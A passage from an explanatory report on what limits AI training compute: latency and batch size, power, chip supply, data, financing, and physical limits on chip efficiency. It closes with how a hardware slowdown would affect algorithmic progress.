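For GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, this gives about 4.4 million tokens per batch, close to what OpenAI used. For the 300 trillion tokens that a model with 15 trillion parameters would need, it gives about 113 million. Training that model with GPT-3's batch size would take 75 million updates, so each would have to finish in a tenth of a second. The larger batches would reduce that to 2.7 million updates, leaving almost three seconds for each.

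Epoch calculates that Zhang's formula would move the fall in utilisation from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, a 150-fold gain from a change in method, with the same chips. The formula comes from models with at most 1.2 billion parameters, so it may not hold for a model 10,000 times larger. But Shane Bergsma and colleagues at the chip company Cerebras also found, in *Power Lines* (2025), that the critical batch size grows as a power of the amount of data.

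Developers could also use fewer layers, although nobody has published good evidence on how much performance they would lose. With DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps before sharing their results. Its inventors reported 500 times less communication between groups. Delays within each group remain, so DiLoCo helps more with bandwidth than with the latency wall. Racks of 72 GPUs also help, since Epoch's 2024 estimates assumed servers with eight.

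### How close will the runs of 2028 to 2031 come?

Nesov's estimates of model size are based on these projections of the largest training runs. Each Blackwell or Rubin processor has two dies, so it counts as two in the table.

| Year | Power for the run | Dies | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 2 × 10²⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 200,000 (H100) | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 0.07 times |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 2.2 to 2.8 million (Blackwell) | 2 × 10²⁸ | 1 times |
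| 2029 | 5 GW | 2.9 million (Rubin) | 8 × 10²⁸ | 4 times |
| 2030 | 7 GW | 4.1 million (Rubin) | 1 × 10²⁹ | 5 times |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 5 million (Feynman) | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 11 times |

On this schedule, developers in 2028 reach the scale at which Epoch estimates utilisation starts to fall, and in 2031 they exceed it by a factor of 11. If they can't increase batch sizes as fast as Zhang's formula allows, they will get less from their chips than Nesov assumes. But the 2031 run is still less than a tenth of the revised limit of 3 × 10³⁰, and about a ninetieth of the latency wall. The comparison is approximate because Epoch modelled networks that use every parameter for each token, while Nesov's models are mixtures of experts.

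The projections also imply that a stall in chip design would matter little through 2031. Training compute grows 170-fold from 2026 to 2031, while the number of dies grows 25-fold and the speed of each grows only sevenfold. Most of that gain in speed comes from chips that already exist. If Nvidia never improved on Rubin, the same 11 gigawatts would power 6.4 million Rubin dies, and the 2031 training run would use about 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP instead of 2.2 × 10²⁹. Nesov's figure for Feynman's speed is a guess, and the loss would be larger if the chip turned out to be better. After 2031 the loss would compound, because each missing generation would have to be made up for with still more chips and power stations.

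### Power, chips and data

Epoch AI's 2024 report estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030:

| Constraint | Supply for one run by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
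| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Depends on batch size and network | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be possible by 2030, and that power would be the first constraint, followed by chips. Nesov projects a run of about the same size by 2031.

Power now looks less restrictive than it did in 2024. Epoch's central estimate was that the best-supplied US company could devote about 8 gigawatts to one training run in 2030. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts across all its uses at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 two years earlier. Epoch cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Patel expects no serious problem with power in the United States, according to the 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*.

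Epoch estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 6 gigawatts of power, assuming that chips became four times as energy-efficient between 2024 and 2030. By Nesov's figures, Rubin does about 3.8 times as many 8-bit operations per joule as the H100, so nearly all of the assumed gain has already been achieved.

The largest single site that Epoch tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater project in Wisconsin, should reach 2.3 gigawatts in 2028, below the 3.5 or so that the recent trend would give by then. Companies take between 1 and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt after starting construction, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, so one could still start a larger site in time. Local opposition may slow construction. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* (2026) cites a count showing that opponents blocked or delayed $156 billion in US data-centre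 projects in 2025, and lawmakers in more than ten states were considering restrictions. Spreading a training run across several sites would help with both problems.

**Chip manufacturing** was the tighter constraint in 2026. Ivan Chiam of SemiAnalysis told the same newspaper that there were too few chips to fill the data centres under construction. The rental price of an H100, a chip from 2022, had risen about 30% since the previous November.

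The shortage in 2025 was in advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not in processor dies (Epoch AI's *Data Insights*). Dies were easier to get because AI used little of TSMC's capacity. Epoch calculated that making 2 million H100s in 2024 would take only about 5% of the 5-nanometre node's output, so TSMC could shift production from phones to AI. As AI takes a larger share, TSMC has less capacity left to shift. Patel expects ASML, the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, to become the main constraint by 2030.

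Even so, supply is on course to exceed Epoch's 2024 estimate. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (2026), Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report a forecast of about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028, but they don't specify whether these are actual chips or H100-equivalents. If they are H100-equivalents, and one company can use 26% of them for a training run, as Epoch assumed, that run would have about 50 million. Another year of growth at the present rate would raise that number above the 100 million that Epoch expected for 2030.

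**Data** is the most uncertain constraint. Epoch estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, and that images and video could add the equivalent of another 400 trillion. Nesov assumes 200 trillion tokens, which a 2031 model would have to train on about four times. Repeating data lets a run continue, but the model learns less from the repeated data. Models can also generate their own training text, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check it. Epoch estimated that this would roughly double the cost of a run, although in 2024 nobody had tried it at the largest scale. A shortage of data is therefore likely to make large runs less worthwhile rather than impossible.

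### Who will pay for the chips?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, The Information reports. At that price, the 3 gigawatts for Nesov's 2028 run would cost $150 billion to build, and the 11 gigawatts for 2031 would cost $550 billion. Renting is much cheaper for a single run. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Dylan Patel, put the price at $10 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt per year, so three months on 11 gigawatts would cost around $30 billion. But someone still has to build the data centres and find other uses for them after the run.

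Chip factories are expensive too. In 2025 TSMC announced plans to spend $165 billion in Arizona on six factories, two packaging plants and a research centre. Yet the same sum would buy only about 3.3 gigawatts of finished data centres at Huang's price. Manufacturers worry most about demand, because a factory takes years to build and has to stay busy for many more. Hindustan Times partly blames the 2026 shortage on equipment makers that had invested too little to keep up.

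Borrowing has been easier than one might expect. In November 2025, when Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue, it announced plans to spend $50 billion on data centres. Lenders have since committed almost that much, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026): $34.5 billion for over a gigawatt of Google's TPUs and $15.2 billion for the buildings. Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the chip loans if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of that protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected part of the chip loans, which is repaid last, pays 8.5%. Epoch concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate constraint.

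AI shares then fell sharply in the autumn. Economists and investors were already worried that technology companies were spending faster than they could profit from AI, as Satariano and colleagues reported. The railway boom of the 1800s and the dot-com boom of the 1990s both led to downturns in which overspending companies went out of business.

A fall in share prices doesn't cancel loans already agreed. Anthropic's lenders, for example, are due to release about $24 billion for chips by summer 2027 as the equipment arrives. But a fall in share prices can make new funding more expensive, and the industry increasingly needs it. Epoch projected in June that the combined capital spending of five large cloud companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. The fall is a warning that funding could quickly become harder to get, but it doesn't yet show that construction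 has slowed. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, and its spending has been growing fourfold a year.

The larger problem is how fast spending would have to grow. Epoch put total AI capital spending in 2026 at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so they can grow faster than the industry for a few years by taking a larger share. If their capacity quadruples every year while the world's triples, they will have about 80% of it within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the whole industry. To keep quadrupling, total spending would have to more than double every year, even with better chips, going from $1 trillion in 2027 to over $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically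 accelerated economic growth.

Investors may slow their spending before then. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that they will expand in steps and wait for returns before each new commitment. Larger projects also take longer to finish, which lengthens each step.

### Which limit comes first?

Chip supply is the first constraint, and it already applied in 2026. Its causes are mostly economic, because packaging plants and memory factories can be expanded, but only with years of work and a lot of money. Money will probably become the main constraint between about 2028 and 2030, unless AI revenue grows fast enough to justify spending several trillion dollars a year.

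The physical limits on clusters are much further away. Falling utilisation could raise costs from about 2028, but larger batches may postpone that. A developer would need about 90 times as many Feynman chips as in Nesov's 2031 run to reach the latency wall of 2 × 10³¹ FLOP in three months. Those chips would use around 1,000 gigawatts, when all the power stations in the United States can produce about 1,200, and would cost about $50 trillion at Huang's price.

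## How much room do the laws of physics leave?

Signal delays would limit the size of clusters only after they had grown larger than anyone could afford. Physics also limits the chips inside them, because every operation takes some energy and every part takes up some space. The best available estimate is that ordinary AI chips could become roughly 130 to 310 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's Rubin before they reach a physical limit, though this could be off by a factor of about five in either direction. Chipmakers are planning far smaller gains than that.

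### The least energy a computation can use

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing information always produces heat. The argument has three steps:

1. A memory cell holding an unknown bit could be in either of two states. Entropy measures how many states a system could be in, and for W equally likely states it is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). The cell's entropy is therefore k ln 2.
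2. Erasing the cell sets it to 0, whatever it held before. That leaves one possible state, and an entropy of zero.
3. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least k ln 2. At temperature T, this means at least kT ln 2 of heat.

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, Landauer's limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit. Rubin does 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second on 1,800 to 2,300 watts, so each operation takes 5 to 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, around 20 million times the limit for erasing one bit.

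That comparison exaggerates the gap, because an operation erases more than one bit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that multiplying two 4-bit numbers switches at least 30 transistors. If each switch erases one bit, Rubin still uses at least 600,000 times the minimum.

### Why ordinary chips can't get close to it

One reason is noise. A transistor keeps its state behind an energy barrier, and random thermal motion sometimes pushes it over the barrier. For a barrier of energy E, the chance of this is roughly e^(−E/kT) per opportunity. If the barrier is only kT ln 2, the chance is one half, so the transistor stores nothing useful. If each of Rubin's transistors had one chance to flip per clock tick, the chip would make about 3,400 errors a second with barriers of 40 kT, and one error every 40 hours with barriers of 60 kT. A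 60 kT barrier is 87 times Landauer's limit. Ho and colleagues likewise allow a factor of 10 to 100 for reliability.

Computing faster also takes more energy. Potapov (2026) points out in *The Finite-Time Exergy Limit of Computation* that Landauer's limit applies to a computer that works infinitely slowly.

Wiring uses the most energy. To send a bit, a chip has to charge a wire, which takes energy equal to the wire's capacitance times the square of the voltage. On-chip wires have a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre, and Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 charges about 240 nanometres of wire for each transistor it switches. At 0.7 volts, this takes 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, or 8,000 times Landauer's limit. Moving data farther takes much more energy. Fetching one bit from DRAM takes about 5 picojoules, as much as 75 to 100 of Rubin's 4-bit operations.

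Smaller wires don't solve this, because capacitance per centimetre depends on a wire's proportions and insulation, not its size. That capacitance stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre from 2007 to 2022. At best, replacing the usual glass insulation with empty space would cut it to a quarter. Lowering the voltage would help more, but the leakage that ended Dennard scaling limits how far it can fall. In theory a transistor can switch at 0.036 volts, but studies that Ho and colleagues cite put the practical minimum at 0.2 or 0.5 volts.

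### How much more efficient could ordinary chips become?

Ho and colleagues combined these costs in one formula:

energy per operation = switches × energy per switch + wires × capacitance per metre × wire length × voltage²

They gave each quantity a range of values that a chip at the limit might reach:

| Quantity | Most optimistic | Least optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J |
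| Transistors switched per 4-bit operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wires charged per 4-bit operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Capacitance per centimetre | 0.2 pF | 2 pF |
| Average wire length | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

They then drew many random combinations from these ranges. The central result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the H100's efficiency after adjusting for the H100's use of numbers with more bits. In their summary, they estimate that efficiency can still improve 50-fold to 1,000-fold.

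Rubin has used up little of that room. By the same estimate, it could improve by a factor of 130 to 170 in 16-bit arithmetic and 240 to 310 in 4-bit arithmetic. The 4-bit range is higher because the estimate assumes that numbers a quarter as long need a sixteenth of the energy, and Rubin's energy use falls by less than that.

The optimistic end of the table assumes technology that nobody has planned. A wire length of 12.5 nanometres implies gates 2.5 nanometres apart, but Imec's roadmap still has them 39 nanometres apart in 2038. The least optimistic length, 190 nanometres, comes from the industry's roadmap for 2037. With that length, the roadmap's 0.6 volts, today's capacitance and a mid-range 300 switches and wires per operation, the formula gives only 12 to 16 times Rubin's 4-bit efficiency.

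An efficiency limit also sets a minimum price for computing. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Even if chips became free, computing would therefore still cost about a tenth as much as it does with chips at that price, and any further saving would need cheaper power or better efficiency. But the limit would still allow very large training runs. At the central estimate, the world's entire energy supply for a year would be enough for about 10³⁵ FLOP, more than 600,000 times Nesov's projection for the largest run of 2031.

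Some designs could beat the estimate because it covers only digital chips that throw away the energy of each switch. A reversible computer would avoid erasing information, so Landauer's limit wouldn't apply to most of its steps. It would move charge gradually and recover most of the energy, but it would need extra circuitry and run more slowly. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank, a specialist in reversible computing, thought researchers had spent tens of millions of dollars on it over several decades, compared with trillions on ordinary computing. That could mean easy discoveries remain, but it also means no industry is ready to build such chips.

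Others hope to gain more by changing models and software along with chips. In *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), researchers from universities and companies including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI set a target of 1,000 times better efficiency in ten years. The target is not a forecast, and chips alone probably couldn't meet it.

### Is the brain close to the limit?

The brain runs on about 20 watts. If it does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate, each operation takes 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, about a third of the energy Rubin uses for a 4-bit operation at peak speed. But across the full range of estimates from Carlsmith's main method, Rubin could be anywhere from 30 times more efficient than the brain to 300 times less efficient.

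At Dettmers's figure of 10²¹ FLOP/s, the brain would have only 2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules for each operation, about seven times Landauer's limit for a single bit. It would have to be almost perfectly efficient, which experts consider unlikely. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert notes that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send one bit, and expects it to be very far from the theoretical limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel also thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computing comes anywhere near that limit.

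This doesn't disprove Dettmers's figure as an estimate of the computation needed for a *simulation*, but a simulation can need far more computation than the job itself. For example, a machine that needs to turn a 0 into a 1, or the reverse, can just use a NOT gate. Aifer, Belateche and colleagues (2025) observe in *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* that simulating the electrical behaviour of a single NOT gate can take millions of operations.

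Jacob Cannell and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about how much more energy-efficient than the brain a computer could be. Yudkowsky put the brain's efficiency about a million times below the thermodynamic limit. Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that it is near the practical limit. He reasons that a synapse does an analogue multiplication, which needs far more energy than flipping a switch, and that wiring uses most of the energy anyway. A reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, rejects his energy analysis. Part of the disagreement is about which limit to use. A brain could be far from Landauer's limit and still be about as efficient as a machine with similar wiring and noise can get.

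### How small can a transistor get?

A transistor turns current off by raising an energy barrier in a strip of silicon. Electrons behave partly like waves, so some of them leak through a barrier only a few nanometres long even when the transistor is off, an effect called quantum tunnelling. Electrons can also tunnel through the insulation between the gate and the strip if it is too thin. One estimate puts the minimum thickness of a glass insulating layer at 1.3 nanometres, with 0.7 needed for insulation and 0.6 to allow for the roughness of its surfaces.

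Small parts are also less uniform. A few misplaced atoms can change the voltage at which a tiny transistor switches, but a chip needs billions of transistors to behave alike. Printing becomes less consistent too, because light arrives as separate photons and a very small feature receives few of them, so the amount of light varies randomly from one feature to the next.

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* collects published estimates of how small a transistor's parts can be and still work. They range from about 0.5 nanometres, the spacing at which a silicon crystal repeats, to 3 nanometres for the length of a gate. In 2020 researchers made a laboratory transistor with a fin 0.6 nanometres wide, but making billions of reliable ones on a chip is much harder. The gates of 7-nanometre chips were 15 nanometres long, several times the largest of these estimates.

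### A forecast that GPUs will plateau

Epoch AI used these limits to forecast when GPUs would stop getting faster, based on 1,948 models released between 2006 and 2021. The researchers considered 21 features of each GPU and found that two of them explained 95% of the variation in speed:

log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size)

By this formula, doubling the number of cores makes a GPU 1.9 times as fast, and halving the process size makes it 1.3 times as fast. Epoch then extended both trends to their limits. Process size stopped falling at a randomly chosen value, usually between 0.7 and 3 nanometres. After that, designers could add cores only by using fewer transistors per core, down to a minimum near the lowest seen in past GPUs, between about 600,000 and a few million.

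Across 1,000 runs, the median date was 2030 for the first limit and 2033 for the second. Epoch concluded that GPU performance would plateau between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic.

Rubin's official 32-bit speed is 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s (Nvidia), so the leading AI chip is already within the predicted range, a year before the plateau was expected to begin at the earliest. This fits the forecast but is only a weak test of it, because the range extends to eight times Rubin's speed. The comparison is also inexact, because Rubin has two dies and Epoch's model assumed GPUs of roughly constant size.

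A more serious problem is that "process size" is only the name of the node. Rubin uses a 3-nanometre process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, but its gates are about 50 nanometres apart. Imec plans a process called A7, or 0.7 nanometres, for 2033, with gates still 42 nanometres apart. The name will then have reached Epoch's hard limit, though perhaps no part of the transistor will have. Epoch defended its choice by showing that the names had tracked the smallest dimension of real transistors fairly well, but they may not continue to.

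The forecast also leaves out the matrix units that perform most AI computation. Rubin does 4-bit arithmetic 270 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. GPUs could therefore plateau in ordinary arithmetic, as Epoch predicted, while becoming much faster at running AI. Epoch acknowledged that its model also left out 3D chips, and that designers might manage with fewer transistors per core once transistors stopped shrinking.

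### The case that physics barely limits AI

Veedrac, a pseudonymous writer on computer hardware, argued in 2021 that physics leaves the size of AI systems effectively unbounded. The argument about chips went as follows:

1. The industry's roadmap implied about a billion transistors per square millimetre by 2028. Nvidia's GPUs of 2020 had about 50 million, so ordinary shrinking could still increase density 20-fold.
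2. Chipmakers could then stack layers of logic, as they already do with flash memory. A block measuring 30 by 30 by 4 millimetres could hold 100 layers, each 40 micrometres thick. It would have nearly 100 trillion transistors, about 270 times as many as Rubin.
3. That block would still use about 2 billion silicon atoms per transistor. If each transistor fitted into a cube 120 atoms wide, with ten times that volume allowed for wiring and power, it would need only 20 million. That's a further factor of 100.
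4. DNA stores a bit in about 50 atoms, so even this would be far from the smallest structure that nature allows.

Distance wouldn't be a barrier either. Neighbouring neurons take about a two-hundredth of a second to exchange a signal, and light travels 1,500 kilometres in that time. A computer could therefore be about the size of the moon before its parts took longer to exchange a signal than neighbouring neurons do.

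This optimism looks justified for storage. Nvidia says that a 100-megawatt data centre can run 40,000 Rubin GPUs with 12 petabytes of high-bandwidth memory in total. Half of that memory would hold 12 quadrillion 4-bit parameters, at least ten times the number of synapses in a human brain. Speed is the problem, because if a request had to pass through all 555 racks in turn, each pass through the model would take about 3.6 seconds by Nesov's formula.

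### Cannell's objection about heat

Cannell replied to Veedrac that energy would become the limit before size did. Designers already leave parts of a chip idle because running everything at once would produce too much heat, a problem known as dark silicon. Doubling the number of transistors without making them more efficient would mostly create more idle ones. Cannell thought stacking would help memory but wouldn't do much for logic.

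If the 100-layer block's transistors each used as much power as one of Rubin's, the block would give off about 480 kilowatts of heat from less than four cubic centimetres. Veedrac suggested running coolant through channels in the silicon, and pointed out that Nvidia runs its chips well above their most efficient speed, so a designer with more transistors could save energy by slowing them down. Those savings can't make up for a 270-fold increase in transistors.

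Cost is another obstacle to stacking layers of logic. Shrinking transistors makes each one cheaper because the same manufacturing steps produce more of them, whereas each extra layer of logic needs its own steps. Flash memory partly avoids this because manufacturers can cut through many identical layers at once.

The better argument for 3D chips is that they shorten the wires. Chen and colleagues write that moving data now takes more energy than computing with it, and they want to put memory and logic in the same stack. This could make chips more efficient without packing much more logic into the same space.

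Cannell forecast a 65% chance that standard AI chips would do ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance of a hundredfold gain. Rubin has already passed the tenfold mark relative to the A100 if its 4-bit operations count, but it is far short if both chips use 16 bits.

### What Veedrac conceded four years later

In a retrospective, Veedrac found that transistor density had fallen below its long-run trend. The densest chips on sale were only about 35% denser than Apple's M1 of 2020, and the industry had postponed one of its targets for closer wiring from 2028 to 2033. After a long gap, the next generation of SRAM would be less than 20% denser. Veedrac admitted not having foreseen how serious the SRAM problem would become.

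New kinds of memory did even worse. In 2021 Veedrac had listed several possible replacements for DRAM, including switches made of carbon nanotubes, and thought one of them was almost certain to succeed. By the time of the retrospective, there was little news of most of them, and 3D XPoint, which had been on sale, had been discontinued. Veedrac concluded that having ten candidates had helped less than expected because new nanotechnologies so rarely succeed. Ordinary DRAM had improved a little faster than Veedrac expected, doubling in density about once a decade, and 3D DRAM now seemed the most likely successor.

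Stacked logic was still too speculative to judge. The prediction about spending held up best, as developers had spent far more on computing than in 2021. The physical limits hadn't changed in those four years, but Veedrac had learned very little from them about which technologies would work.

### Building a model into a block of glass

Another way to run very large models is to give up programmable hardware. In *Physical Foundation Models* (2026), Wright, Wang and colleagues propose devices that can run only one trained model, with its parameters built into the material. Their main example is a long block of glass. Tiny variations in how the glass bends light would act as the parameters, each taking up about one cubic micrometre. A pulse of light would carry the input, and the computation would happen as the light travelled through the glass. Most of the energy would go into producing and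 measuring the light, so energy use would grow much more slowly than model size.

| Parameters | Size of the glass | Energy per pass | Energy per pass on GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 1 mm × 1 mm × 1 m | 100 microjoules | 1 joule |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 cm × 1 cm × 10 m | 1 millijoule | 1 kilojoule |
| 10¹⁸ | 10 cm × 10 cm × 100 m | 10 millijoules | 1 megajoule |

The last column assumes one picojoule per 8-bit operation. Rubin needs about a tenth of that at peak speed, so the advantage is probably a tenth of what the table shows. It would still be huge, but nobody has built such a device or designed one in detail. Wright and colleagues describe their figures for the surrounding electronics as rough guesses that may be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

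The design gives up a lot in return:

- **Updates:** Owners would need new hardware for each new model, perhaps every year.
- **Training:** The glass can only run a model. Engineers would first have to train it on other machines, while also simulating how light moves through the glass.
- **Identical copies:** Small manufacturing differences would make each block behave slightly differently, so each might need its own corrections.
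- **Repair:** Nobody could fix a microscopic defect, although owners might replace a damaged section.

Training is the biggest obstacle for a model with 10¹⁵ parameters. If the model used every parameter for every token and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, it would need about 10³² FLOP. That is roughly 550 times Nesov's projection for 2031 and beyond Epoch's latency wall. Wright and colleagues suggest connecting thousands of smaller devices and training only a digital manager to coordinate them, but nobody knows whether that would match one large model.

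The start-up Taalas has already built a more modest version, a chip called HC1 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model wired into it. It reportedly produces about 10,000 tokens per second for each user, ten times as fast as a GPU, and uses a tenth of the power. The chip still has to store and move each conversation's cache, which isn't fixed in advance. Such chips make most sense for a model that many people will use unchanged for a year or more.

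### Why distant limits say little about the next ten years

Hardware trends have often stopped well short of any fundamental limit. Voltages stopped falling in the early 2000s, but by Ho and colleagues' figures, switching a logic gate still takes at least 35,000 times as much energy as Landauer's limit. SRAM cells stopped shrinking at about 145 nanometres, or hundreds of atoms, across. Engineers ran into leakage and wiring problems long before components approached the size of an atom.

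The size of the remaining gap also doesn't determine how fast chipmakers will close it. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the historical trend, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still reported that pace in 2026. Other measures give much slower rates:

| Rate of improvement | Gain in ten years | Time to a 200-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's trend of 40% a year | 29-fold | 16 years |
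| TSMC's expected 2.3-fold gain in five years | 5-fold | 32 years |
| H100 to Rubin, in 16-bit arithmetic | 2- to 3-fold | 50 to 100 years |

Ho and colleagues' central estimate leaves room for all three, so a forecaster can't use it to choose among them. Physics would matter within about a decade only if the limit is near the bottom of their range and chips keep improving at the fastest of these rates. Chips could then improve only 25- to 60-fold over Rubin, and chipmakers would reach that limit in the second half of the 2030s.

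## If hardware progress slowed, how much would AI progress slow?

If chips stopped improving but spending on them kept growing at its recent pace, AI would probably progress a fifth to a third more slowly. If the number of chips could hardly grow either, progress could slow by more than half. The size of the slowdown depends mostly on whether researchers can keep finding better algorithms without more and more computing power, and on how much of that work AI can do itself.

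### Effective compute

Researchers often combine hardware and software into one measure:

effective compute = physical training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a new method reaches an old model's performance with a third of the operations, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. *GATE* (2025), a paper presenting an economic model of AI automation, forecasts capabilities from effective compute but acknowledges that this measure leaves out a lot.

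The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours estimates in its guide *Will we have AGI by 2030?* that training compute has grown about 4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, so effective compute has grown 12-fold a year. It attributes the growth in training compute to higher spending (2.5-fold a year) and to faster chips that suit AI better (1.7-fold).

Nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so most researchers infer it from the progress that compute doesn't explain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), from Epoch AI, fitted a scaling law with a time trend to more than 200 published results. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used time horizons instead in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the AI can complete half the time. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained old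 and new kinds of model and compared them in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

| Source | Evidence | Growth per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Published results, 2012–2023 | 2.8x | 1.8x to 5.3x |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons and training compute | 3.5x | 1.9x to 37x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1x | not given |

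The gap between the central estimates grows large over five years, with 2.1x a year multiplying to 41x and 3.5x a year to 525x. The Epoch AI figure may also be too high. Models with better algorithms usually also had more compute, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Whitfill has argued elsewhere that correcting for this could cut the estimated total gain since 2012 about tenfold.

### Do better algorithms need more compute?

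A shortage of compute could slow progress in algorithms in two ways. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and some ideas help only in large models. Gundlach and colleagues studied whether the gains from better algorithms depend on scale.

In one study, researchers changed one component at a time in a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The researchers also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. All the tested improvements together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate reductions.

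Next they trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest loss, but 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold:

- Switching from LSTMs to Transformers gave a factor of 352.
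- Replacing Kaplan's advice on model size with Hoffmann's gave 3.7.
- Everything else they counted gave 2.6.

With a small computing budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold. On this account, much of the progress that seems to come from steady new discoveries comes from developers getting more out of the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, as their computing budgets grew.

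The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with more and more compute. Their efficiency appears to rise 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but doesn't rise at all when compared with ordinary Transformers, because their advantage over those stays at twofold.

The factor of 352 comes from a long extrapolation, so it is sensitive to small errors in the estimated rate at which the LSTM improves with scale. Researchers have spent far more time learning to scale Transformers than LSTMs, so tuning LSTMs better might narrow the gap. The experiments also didn't test better training data, and the analysis stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning was worth a tenfold increase in training compute.

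*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past gains favoured large models but questions what this means for the future. It illustrates extreme dependence on scale with this formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If the quality of algorithms is already ahead of training compute, better algorithms achieve nothing until compute catches up. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because their compute budgets kept growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at the scale they had.

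If compute growth slowed, algorithmic progress would probably slow too, but less than proportionally. DeepSeek had restricted access to chips, yet 80,000 Hours calculates that DeepSeek-V3 was about ten times as efficient as GPT-4, which was two years older. That gain was roughly on trend. Small models have also improved quickly, as the densing law describes, though partly because developers trained them for longer. This evidence is not conclusive, because DeepSeek and the makers of small models could borrow ideas that others had developed with larger budgets.

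### A worked example

Suppose that physical compute has been growing 4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold. These inputs are illustrative, as are the two slowdowns below:

- **Chips stop improving:** Spending keeps growing, so physical compute still grows 2.5-fold a year.
- **Compute growth collapses:** Physical compute grows only 1.5-fold a year. 80,000 Hours gets about this figure by supposing that a shortage of lithography machines limits growth in the number of chips to 20% a year from 2029, while each chip improves by 30% a year.

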